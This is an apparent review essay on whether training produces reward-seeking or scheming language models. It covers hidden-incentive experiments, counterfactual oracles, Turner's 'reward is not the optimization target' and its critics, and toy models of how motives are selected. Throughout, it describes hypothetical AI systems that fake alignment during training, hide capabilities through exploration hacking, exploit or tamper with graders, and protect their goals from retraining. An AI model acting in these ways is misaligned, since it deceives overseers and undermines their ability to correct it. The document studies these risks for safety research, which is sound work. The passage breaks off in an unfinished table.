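He later revised his view and named two differences that matter for safety. A loss is usually simpler to compute than a reward and so harder to hack, though he doubted that anyone should rely on this. Supervised learning also doesn't explore, so it can't find a hack by chance and reinforce it. A trained model could still hack its loss if it had itself become an optimiser that searches for outputs that will lower the loss. The search for a hack therefore has to come from the model in supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning it can also come from the training algorithm.

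Participants disagreed about how likely supervised training is to produce such a model. Dai suggested that a system that cares about the number in a particular memory location would answer a very wide range of questions well until it found an output that let it overwrite the number. Someone replied that trained systems should acquire simpler objectives that they can specify in terms of their inputs, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain and no explicit concern for spreading their DNA. Dai answered that these simpler objectives would fit less well if the data were diverse enough. Another participant pointed to label errors. A system might at first aim for accurate answers, then discover that its training computer stores a supervisory answer that nearly always matches the accurate one. When a label error makes the two differ, the stored answer fits the training signal better.

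The labelled questions above support only part of this. The 50 errors favour a system that tracks the stored answer over one that tracks the truth. But a system that would overwrite the stored answer scores the same as one that would only predict it, because both give the same 1,000 answers. If supervised training does produce systems that would overwrite the answer, the reason must be something other than a better score, such as which objectives a neural network learns most easily.

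### When the prediction changes the label

A system's predictions can affect the labels used to score them. If a system forecasts share prices and keeps learning after release, its labels are prices from a market that has already reacted to its forecasts. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors believe the forecast, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets full reward for an accurate forecast.

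*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a simple model of such an effect, in which companies' profits respond to published forecasts. A company that would make a profit of c without a forecast makes 0.7c + 0.6o after a forecast of o. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the forecast is 6. If a developer keeps retraining the forecaster on the published results, the forecast rises to 7.8, but the company then makes 8.88. The forecast keeps rising toward 10.5, where it comes true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

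Each update moves the forecast to the latest result as if that result had been fixed all along. No step searches for a forecast that will come true. Under a different rule, the updates might never settle. If the profit were 12 − o, a forecast of 4 would lead to a profit of 8 and a forecast of 8 would lead to a profit of 4, so the forecaster would alternate between the two forever. Demski made the same point about learning algorithms in general, that they don't choose a self-fulfilling prediction and may cycle without settling.

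A score-seeking forecaster would use its influence on outcomes to raise its score. If any of several forecasts would come true once it was made, the forecaster would choose the one that made the outcome easiest to predict. For example, it might forecast a company's bankruptcy because a bankrupt company's shares are very easy to predict. It might also accept a worse score now to get easier questions later, though ordinary retraining on results would discourage this.

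### An experiment on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence. They call an incentive for a behaviour "hidden" if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not.

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both are random with an average of 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will be exactly 0. Suppose each number otherwise has a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the error on y₂ but, from the next round onwards, removes the error of 1 on y₁, which reduces the total to about 1.25.

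Gradient descent almost never found this solution. When the learner predicts 0.6 for y₂, the update compares this with a number that averages 0 and pulls the prediction back down. The update gives the 0.6 no credit for the easier y₁ that follows.

Krueger and colleagues then put a second algorithm, population-based training, around the first. It runs many learners in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 for y₂ has an easy y₁ to predict, so it scores well and is copied. In large populations, learners often ended up exploiting the influence, although the loss function had not changed. This happened more often when the intervals between replacements were shorter.

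The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent's objective to include only the current reward, so it should always defect. Agents trained with a plain policy gradient method learned to defect, but when the researchers added population-based training, agents often learned to cooperate.

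This happened even when the outer algorithm compared agents after every step, before cooperation could bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the agents are compared. To test this, they ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, without any outer algorithm. Most of the agent's experience of cooperating came right after earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time.

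In these tests, whether a learner passed did not depend on whether it was trained on labels or rewards. Plain gradient descent passed the supervised test and a plain policy gradient passed the reinforcement learning test, but both failed once an outer algorithm selected learners by their results. None of the learners could have had a motive in any ordinary sense. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single adjustable number, too simple to represent a grader.

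A simulated news recommender gave a similar result under slightly more realistic conditions. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and showing an article in the top position increased that user's interest in its topic. Users who liked what they saw also came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, so a learner needed some skill to exploit its influence on users. Because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows only that the choice of algorithm can increase it.

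They also tried context swapping, a remedy that keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that sacrifices its own score helps whichever learner comes next. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender.

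In a comment on Dai's post, Christiano proposed a useful way to spot such cases in advance, which is to ask whether having a given property makes a policy more likely to come out of the algorithm. Another commenter had imagined an algorithm that resets the model's weights at random after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Any model that lasts long under this algorithm must behave in ways that lead to success in later episodes. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism of this kind in the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. However, a company that trains several versions of a language model and keeps the one with the best results is running a mild form of the outer selection in Krueger's experiments.

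Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that systems that plan beyond the current episode might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if the algorithm gives them no advantage. The experiments don't test this possibility. Dai doubted that gradient descent would settle on such a system, because sacrificing the current score increases the current loss, so further training should remove that behavior. Hubinger replied that in reinforcement learning, an agent that learns to plan ahead within an episode may keep planning past its end, especially if its actions in one episode can affect the next.

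### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is designed to restore a label that is independent of the forecast when forecasts influence outcomes. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and at least one possible answer would manipulate people into releasing it.

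The design scores an answer only when nobody reads it. Suppose the developers ask for a company's profit next quarter. With some small probability, say one time in a hundred, they hide the answer from everyone. An automated program waits for the real profit and scores the hidden answer against it. In the other 99 cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and people read its answer afterwards. Its reward is

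R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit, o is the forecast and S measures accuracy. If S is minus the squared error, the expected reward is highest when o equals the average profit in the cases where the answer stays hidden. In those cases nobody has read o, so o can't affect F. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because by the time anyone reads it the chance of reward has gone.

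Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits. For example, the network correctly learned to answer 6 for a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, but the company made 7.8 once the forecast was published. The label is fixed because the network is trained to predict what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast, rather than what happens after publication.

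Dai points out that this is supervised learning that never stops, with training examples chosen at random. Christiano had described the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers label a random fraction of the cases, chosen only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be labeled, it can't behave well only on those. The post *problems with counterfactual oracles* separates training episodes, in which only a secure automated program receives the answer, from use episodes, in which people read the answer and the system doesn't learn.

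The arrangement limits what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden, or the answer can't be scored. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. A commenter on Dai's post noted that rival groups could cause the same problem unintentionally. If each group runs its own oracle on the stock market and hides answers at different times, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced.

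Some difficulties remain even if everyone follows the rules. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would ignore all the consequences of its predictions, and that training is unlikely to produce one by default. Everitt and colleagues had assumed close to the opposite, that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting after release as if its answers had no effect. Independent labels alone can't determine which kind of system training produces, because a system that ignores its influence and one that would use it may give the same answers when those answers have no influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers counterfactual oracles safer than ordinary ones only to the extent that they make a system ignore consequences. It adds that the versions people know how to build are less safe than some that nobody yet knows how to build.

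Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a case in which the label is independent of the oracle and still wrong. Suppose the oracle expects a hostile government to take control of the computer that will record next year's profits. The oracle then scores best by predicting whatever that government will enter, and the government can choose entries that make the forecast serve its own ends. An oracle that aimed at the true profit would ignore the takeover and score lower. Training on text that already exists avoids this problem, because nobody can change the next word after the model has predicted it.

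## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Training may not produce a score-seeking model, even where one would get higher marks than an honest model. Although textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a well-trained agent will not necessarily try to get reward. In 2022 he expected trained agents to care mainly about other things, such as the tasks that had earned them reward, and only weakly about reward itself.

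"Reward is not the optimization target" makes two claims, one predicting what trained agents will value and the other about what a reward is. In training, a reward only determines how far to change the weights, although people often read a reward of 1 for a tidy room as a statement of how good a tidy room is. In the plain policy gradient method, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. This second claim could be true even if training did produce agents that pursue reward.

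### The steps of the argument

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press reinforces what the robot has just done. The robot's network is probably processing the trash and the bin at that moment, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is trash straight ahead, grab it". Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the robot would enjoy.

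"Reward is not the optimization target" originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. The essay was corrected in November 2022, because this isn't true in general of policy gradient methods. The revised version says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that this shapes the network. The correction weakens the argument a little, because training can produce computations that the network didn't have before. For example, an image classifier starts with random weights, and gradient descent still builds features for recognising objects.

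Turner next argues that reward doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward. Someone who eats pizza with friends may be thinking about the friends and the way to the shop, and the pleasure of eating reinforces those thoughts. If they were also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would get stronger too, and they might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner therefore thinks the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already acts for the sake of reward.

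Turner argues that there is no more reason to expect a robot to think about getting reward early in training than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to think about making the wall blue, which nobody expects. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward depends on what the robot does, while the wall is blue whether or not the robot succeeds.

Turner then argues that although training keeps whatever gets a lot of reward, it need not favour agents that want reward. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. An agent that wants any of the three does equally well, as with Carlsmith's gold coins.

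Some theorems seem to guarantee more than this, because they prove that a learning algorithm will eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. After ten rounds, a large reward ten steps away raises the value of the agent's present situation. Turner points out that if people learned this way, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to take it. An agent that learns from experience is guaranteed to find the best behaviour only if it tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

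The last step concerns an agent that already has another goal and understands how training works. A robot that cares about putting trash away can predict that pressing its reward button would make it care about pressing the button, and that it would then put away less trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals and explains why people usually don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward directly. One reader of his later work doubted this, and suspected that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward in the long run.

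This step holds only if the robot acquires its goal before it discovers the button. If it bumps into the button early in training, the reward will reinforce pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects. A robot that doesn't want reward might also seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that such a robot would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

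### Whether thinking about reward earns more of it

Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He concluded that gradient descent should tend to find agents that choose actions for their expected reward. He acknowledged that gradient descent doesn't always find the model with the best score, but he considered a better score a strong initial reason to expect one model over another.

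The red-object example avoids this objection by assuming that reward and success always coincide. Christiano thought they rarely do unless designers design the reward with extraordinary care. With the careless verifier described earlier, for example, a model that lists numbers scores higher than an honest one, so selection favours wanting reward over wanting success.

He also challenged the idea that training can't lead an agent to think about reward if it doesn't do so at the start. A language model such as GPT-3 begins with no grasp of what words mean and presumably relies on simple statistical associations at first. If training can get it to represent meanings, it is unclear why training couldn't get an agent that thinks about tasks to think about reward.

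Turner replied that pointing to a better score gives a reason for something to happen but doesn't trace how it happens. His example was an agent that earns reward by moving right to the exit of a maze. The agent has to tell exits from walls to know when to move right, so training should develop features for the layout of the maze. There is no similar pressure to develop features for the place in a computer's memory where the reward is stored. He added that supervised learning is very different, because a label gives an exact gradient towards the desired output.

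The maze example works well as long as reaching the exit is the only way to earn reward. Suppose a bug also rewards any agent that touches the left wall three times, but only in mazes of a certain size. To exploit it, an agent needs features that represent when the bug works. Those features still don't represent the memory location, but they do represent how the grader behaves, which is closer to reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it than to Turner's narrower idea.

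Another commenter argued that small gaps between the reward and the task may be enough to favour score-seeking, because when people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about what the rater will mark highly. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like learning algorithms might produce goals, agreed that this holds if other things are equal, but said they may not be. For example, regularization, which penalises some settings of the weights, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Christiano's objection is therefore strong when graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, and weaker when the gain from thinking about the grader is small compared with the penalty for doing so.

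### The comparison with evolution

Turner uses an example from biology to argue that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means how many copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives. Yet people care about food, friends and their children, and hardly anyone tries to maximize copies of their genes.

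This counterexample is enough to refute the guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely training is to produce reward-seeking. Christiano thought that people have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who thrive, and that further selection would strengthen it. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so evolution could hardly have given them an explicit wish to spread genes, whereas language models are trained on a lot of text about reward.

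Byrnes pointed out that the discussion was mixing two comparisons. The first was to evolution, which selects genes over many generations, and the second was to a person's brain, which learns within a lifetime from internal rewards for things like eating and friendship. Christiano doubted that the second comparison was informative either, because he thought the brain does much more than reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that a program for a reinforcement learning agent also has many other parts, such as one that learns to predict the world, and people still call it a reinforcement learning agent.

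The lifetime comparison doesn't clearly favour Turner. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it without the pleasure. This resembles the choice in his own definition of a reward optimizer, although he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal. He concludes that people often care about reward to some degree, and some care about it strongly. He expected reward to be a secondary value for AI agents, because they would first learn to care about things like trash.

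### Avoiding the experiences that would change a goal

In his reply to Christiano, Turner described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that gets fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and training never changes its goal.

The formula for the expected step, p(r − mean r), shows how this could work. With a reward of 100, the expected step towards blueberries is about 0.1 if the agent enters the maze once in a thousand attempts, and about 0.0001 if it enters once in a million. In the second case, the agent has only a 1% chance of entering even once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward has no effect if the agent never collects it.

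A commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update must also foresee the reward, since the reward causes the update. The commenter thought that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew anything about the brain's reward system, so an agent might learn to avoid such habits too. He was describing one way training could fail to reach the highest reward, and he didn't know how often it would happen.

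Byrnes defended a more cautious version of the same idea. In an agent's first few tasks, reward and success may agree closely, and the agent may come to want success, reward or both. If it mostly wants success and is clever enough, it may avoid situations where the two differ, much as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. He would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". He meant this as a description of the algorithms, not as reassurance about safety, because the same agent might protect its goals before they were the ones its designers wanted. Christiano still thought that incomplete exploration would rarely teach an agent to want success instead of reward, because the two would have to agree almost perfectly in everything the agent encountered.

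Another participant noticed that a well-known argument about learned goals predicts the opposite behaviour. It predicts that an agent that loves raspberries will take the blueberry, because a low reward would lead training to replace its goal. This is essentially the model Carlsmith worries about. Byrnes suggested that the two predictions assume different kinds of learning. The agent does best to earn as much reward as possible and so keep its goal if training compares whole policies at the end of each episode, whereas it does better to avoid rewards that would corrupt its values if every reward immediately changes them.

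Policy-gradient training of language models scores a finished answer, but the update also strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Suppose the model reasons that it should take the blueberry to keep its love of raspberries. The reward could strengthen this whole line of thought or just the habit of taking blueberries, and the participants didn't settle which to expect. In the first case, the model would get better at seeking a high score without valuing the score for its own sake.

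### Agents that plan

The essay's most persistent critic has been gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning. He starts from the difference between model-free methods, which learn what to do in each situation, and model-based methods, which learn or receive a model of the world and use it to plan. A program that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest reward is optimizing reward. Turner agreed, and had already made the same point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

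During this exchange Turner realised that he hadn't clearly stated the scope of his essay. On 18 September 2023 he added a note explaining that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which include the methods most relevant to language models. In the original essay he had suggested that its main lessons would also apply more generally.

The two still disagreed about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a neural network that estimates who is winning. Turner thought that much of its strength comes from the network, which could have learned to value things that usually accompany winning, such as capturing pieces, but gwern saw the network as only a shortcut for the search. If the program searches far enough, it reaches the end of the game, and the true result replaces any mistaken estimate. Turner's point seems right when the search is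 short and gwern's when it is long, so how far AlphaZero optimizes reward depends partly on how long it can search.

Restricting the argument to model-free methods doesn't fully protect Turner's conclusion either, because a model-free method can train a network that plans. Gwern illustrates this with a choice between two levers. Suppose a developer trains a simple network that receives no input, and the left lever gives reward. The network learns to pull left. If the developer stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left forever. Turner's argument describes this network well.

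Suppose the developer uses the same training method on a recurrent network, which has a memory, shows it the rewards it has received so far, and occasionally swaps the levers during training. Once training is over and its weights are fixed, this network might respond to a swap by pulling the wrong lever five times and then changing to the other one. It has learned to infer from a run of failures that the levers have probably been swapped. For example, if the good lever gives a reward half the time, the bad lever never does, and there is a 1% chance of a swap before each pull, six failures in a row make it more likely than not that the current lever is the bad one.

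The example shows that a method with no concept of reward can produce a system that tracks reward and adapts to it. gwern makes the same point about evolution, which can't plan but produced people who play Go to win. However, the second network depends on receiving its past rewards as input, and a language model normally doesn't receive them in policy-gradient training. A closer parallel is a coding agent that reads test reports or can open the program that grades its work. gwern notes that if the input stated which lever would give a reward, the network would learn to use that information and could choose correctly without failing first.

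He applies the argument differently to language models. People plan and pursue rewards, and a model trained to predict what people write learns to imitate them. He therefore considers language models model-based in the relevant sense, and sees little difference between next-token training and PPO as possible sources of goal-directed behaviour. He thinks such behaviour depends on how much of it the data contains and whether the network is large enough, and trained for long enough, to learn it. This supports the view that supervised training can supply the ability to seek reward. But a model that can imitate reward-seekers won't necessarily act like one by default, since the same data also includes writing by people who just try to get the sum right.

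### What language models already know about reward

Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning would change the starting point in ways he hadn't analysed. He continued to rely on the older picture for some time. Commenting as TurnTrout on work about reward hacking, he complained about its comparison of the AI to people who already want money. He said the AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is simply updated by it, but he was willing to say that the model optimized for passing the tests.

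In December 2025 Turner withdrew part of the argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, when the system would have learned nothing about reward. That may be true of a newborn child or a robot with a randomly initialised network. But before its first reinforcement learning step, a language model has been trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and agents that cheat, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner explained that in 2022 he hadn't yet understood language models deeply and had mostly been picturing robots.

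He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

- Pretraining text often portrays clever AI systems as trying to get reward. A model that regards itself as a clever AI system may act out this stereotype.
- Language models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so it would probably be easy to make one prioritise reward on purpose. A developer could simply tell it to, or could include the instruction while generating training examples and leave it out when training on them.
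- Models know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so his original account of how reward shapes an agent now allows it to strengthen reward-seeking.

Only the third reason is specifically about reinforcement learning. The first is about what a model learns by predicting text, and the method Turner suggests under the second could use ordinary finetuning.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to present a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

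1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Telling the system to maximize reward, or finetuning it on demonstrations of reward maximization, doesn't count.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

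These conditions are stricter than the 2022 definition, which required only the choice. A model that regularly took full marks for a blank page but never interfered with the marking would be a reward optimizer under that definition, yet it would not disprove the prediction. The same is true of many models that Højmark and colleagues count as reward-seeking, such as one that writes whatever it thinks its grader likes. The prediction could therefore be correct even if less extreme reward-seeking became common.

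His second prediction is about where the behaviour would come from. It fails only if the first prediction fails and there is also evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on stereotypes about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by replicating the result in a model that had never read about AI, showing that the behaviour survives a reliable method of removing stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or giving a credible analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone. This is close to asking how much of a model's reward-seeking comes from labels and how much from rewards. If only the first prediction failed, next-token training might still have supplied the motive, and reinforcement learning might only have brought it out.

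Olli Järviniemi, reviewing *Reward is not the optimization target*, still thought it worth pointing out that agents don't pursue reward simply by definition, but he wished he had made clearer that the essay is compatible with them pursuing it. He considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and was unsure how strategic they would become.

### How much of the argument applies to labels

Turner remarks that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, and the first steps of his argument carry over easily. A loss changes the weights without giving the model a reason to think about losses, and selecting for a low loss favors predicting the label just as strongly as seeking a low loss. On this part of the argument, neither supervised nor reinforcement learning should be expected to produce score-seeking by default.

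The parts of the argument about exploration and self-protection don't carry over to supervised learning in the same way, because they rely on the agent's influence over its own training data. A model can't protect its habits by avoiding a label in a fixed dataset. If a developer makes "enter the maze" the label, the step towards entering is almost 1, even if the model was very unlikely to choose it.

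The step Turner withdrew matters most in reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning, because there a reward can directly strengthen thoughts about the grader. Knowing about reward isn't enough for this, because if attempts that mention the grader pass exactly as often as the others, the expected update toward mentioning it is zero. The withdrawn argument was a reason to think that no such thoughts would arise for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and Christiano's objection is a reason to expect that it would strengthen them once they appear.

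In ordinary finetuning, the model may know just as much about graders, but it learns to predict reasoning that somebody else wrote. Computations inside the network that anticipate the answer key could still help lower the loss, but they would help a model that merely matches labels just as much. Finetuning on filtered samples is an exception, because the model wrote the reasoning itself. If it reached some of the approved answers by reasoning about the grader, it learns to reason that way again.

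## When reasoning about the score improves the score

A model with situational awareness may recognise "What is 7 × 8?" as a training question and know roughly how the training program will score its answer. This knowledge rarely helps a model trained on labels score better than one that simply predicts the label. It can raise the score of a model trained on rewards a lot, but only where the grader accepts something other than good work.

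### Knowing about the loss and knowing about the labels

When the label is fixed, a model that optimizes for a low loss still has to predict the label, which a label-matching model does directly. Reasoning about the loss first adds the risk of mistakes noted earlier and uses some of the limited computation that a network can do for each token.

Knowing how people produced the labels helps a model predict them, as with the answer key whose compiler always rounded down. On web text, a model predicts better if it can tell a textbook from a joke forum. Even facts about AI training can lower the loss, as when the text is a conversation that an earlier language model wrote. But all of this is evidence about what the label will be, so a label-matching model can use it as readily as a score-seeking one.

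Knowledge of the loss formula matters only when a model has to give a single number. Suppose a question appears five times in the data, labeled 1 four times and 6 once. The best single answer is 2 if the loss is squared error and 1 if it is absolute error, so "predict the label" doesn't determine the answer. A language model trained with cross-entropy loss doesn't have to choose, because it gives every option a probability and can match the true proportions. Even with squared error, gradient descent would move the answer to 2 without any reasoning about the formula.

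One commenter in the discussion with Dai likened caring about the stored loss to caring about the spread of DNA. The comparison is weaker for today's language models, which already know what a loss is. An animal that understood genes might have found ways to leave more descendants, but a predictor that understands losses still can't do better on a fixed label than one that predicts it well.

### Low loss as a means to something else

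The same commenter made an exception for systems that have other goals and only pretend to share their trainers' goals. Such a system might care about its loss because of what a high loss would do to it. The definitions in *Scheming AIs* allow for this, because Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for any feedback that determines how the weights change, including feedback outside reinforcement learning.

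The earlier example of web pages that disagree about 7 × 8 shows why accurate prediction would suit this system. If 95% of the pages give 56, 5% give 54 and the model predicts exactly those proportions, the steps on each logit average out to zero. Suppose the model has the goal of making people get arithmetic wrong, and this goal raises its probability for 54 to 0.20. The average step on the logit for 54 becomes 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so training pushes against the goal's influence. A model that foresaw this could make the same accurate predictions as a label-matching model during training and pursue the goal afterwards.

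It is less clear whether this would protect the goal. Carlsmith points out that training continues to adjust a model that already scores well for the sake of a later goal. If the model's goals are not separate from its abilities, improving the abilities may change the goals as well. The goal might also drift because almost any later goal would produce the same behaviour, so the score does not favour the one the model started with.

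Situational awareness alone doesn't give a model a reason to pursue a high score. Carlsmith describes a model that has learned to follow its curiosity within the current episode, even when that conflicts with honesty. It may know that training will penalise this, but it doesn't care what happens after the episode, so it follows its curiosity anyway and reveals that it puts curiosity ahead of honesty. Even a model with longer-term goals might decide that scoring well is a poor way to achieve them.

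Labels also make it harder for an aware model to hide what it can do. Suppose a model would rather not become good at finding security flaws. In reinforcement learning, it can avoid writing a working attack, leaving no success to reward. Carlsmith calls this "exploration hacking". It works when developers can recognise a solution but can't produce one themselves. If they already have a solution, they can train the model on it as a label, which the model can't avoid.

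### Which motives training selects

In Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model, an AI's motives compete for influence over its actions. A motive causes actions, the actions earn a score, and the score determines how much influence the motive has after training. The motives most likely to survive training are those whose actions do most to get them selected. Mallen calls these motives "fit," a term borrowed from biology.

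Given the careless verifier described earlier, a reward-seeking model lists numbers because it expects the verifier to accept them. A schemer, which wants power later for some other purpose, lists them because a high score should help it stay in use. A third model has several narrow motives that happen to work in training, such as listing numbers when it is stuck and flattering people who rate its answers. All three get the same score, which is higher than an honest model's.

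According to Redwood Research, reward-seekers, schemers and a well-adjusted mixture of narrow motives are all about equally fit, so other properties must determine which of them training produces. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations than it reinforces any narrow habit. This favours both the reward-seeker and the schemer over the mixture. However, the schemer also has to keep checking whether a high score still serves its long-term goal. If the answer during training is always yes, the check never changes the model's behaviour and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that just seeks a high score.

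In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith similarly guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simplicity of its goal helps it, and he suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. He still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for an aware, goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans and trained by the standard methods of 2023. A schemer might also sacrifice reward deliberately, for instance by hiding an ability or planting a flaw in the company's code. If it does this in one episode in a hundred and earns nothing in those episodes, its average reward is 0.99 while a consistent reward-seeker gets 1, so the two are no longer equally fit.

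How developers respond to the results also affects a motive's fitness. If they discard any model that visibly chases reward, they favour models that will give up some reward to stay in use. Redwood Research warns that this could replace reward-seekers with models that are harder to detect. Developers can also make good motives fitter through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader. A model that wants to follow instructions will then exploit the grader too, so it doesn't lose reward.

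Mallen acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, though he thinks this reflection could be the main influence on those motives. The model also leaves out most of the detail of how training leads from one motive to another.

### The effect of the starting point

If two motives earn the same reward, the one that was more common at the start tends to win. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, demonstrates this with three imaginary ways of thinking. One usually fails the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, like the answers 56 and 65 in the earlier example, but one of them leads to bad behavior in situations that training didn't cover. All of Geodesic's runs looked the same from the outside during training. In the new situations, the outcome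 depended on which way of thinking had been more common at the start.

A different calculation by Geodesic compares honest work with a hack. Honest work solves 80% of the tasks, while the hack always passes. Suppose the model works honestly in 10% of attempts, hacks in 1% and fails in the rest, so that its average reward is 0.09. The formula p(r − mean r) then gives an expected step of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071 for honest work and 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.0091 for the hack. Honest work therefore grows almost eight times as fast at first, even though it earns less reward per attempt.

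The order reverses later. When honest work makes up 99% of attempts and the hack 1%, the average reward is 0.802, so the step for the hack is +0.00198 and the step for honest work is −0.00198. If training goes on long enough, the hack takes over. With small batches of samples, it can also take over early by chance, even from a starting point that looked safe.

In Geodesic's calculation, honest work never gets better than 80%. Real training also makes the model better at the task itself, so by the time the model has learned to think about its grader well, there may be little left to gain from it.

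### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this race into a small mathematical model. It sorts the model's attempts at a task into those in which the model thinks about reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is

R = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂

where p is the chance that the model thinks about reward, s₁ is its average reward when it does and s₂ is its average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls s₂ the "local skill", because it consists of habits that work in one environment (a kind of task together with its grader) and may not carry over to another.

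Training can't set p, s₁ and s₂ directly. Each one depends on an adjustable number, which a logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns into a value between 0 and 1. The slope of R with respect to each adjustable number gives the training step:

- for p: p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)
- for s₁: p·s₁(1 − s₁)
- for s₂: (1 − p)·s₂(1 − s₂)

The model thinks about reward more often only if doing so earns more (s₁ > s₂). Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

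Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model thinks about reward in 1% of its attempts and earns an average of 0.6 in them, compared with 0.4 in the others. If all three numbers have the same learning rate, the first steps are as follows.

| Quantity | Starting value | Calculation | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
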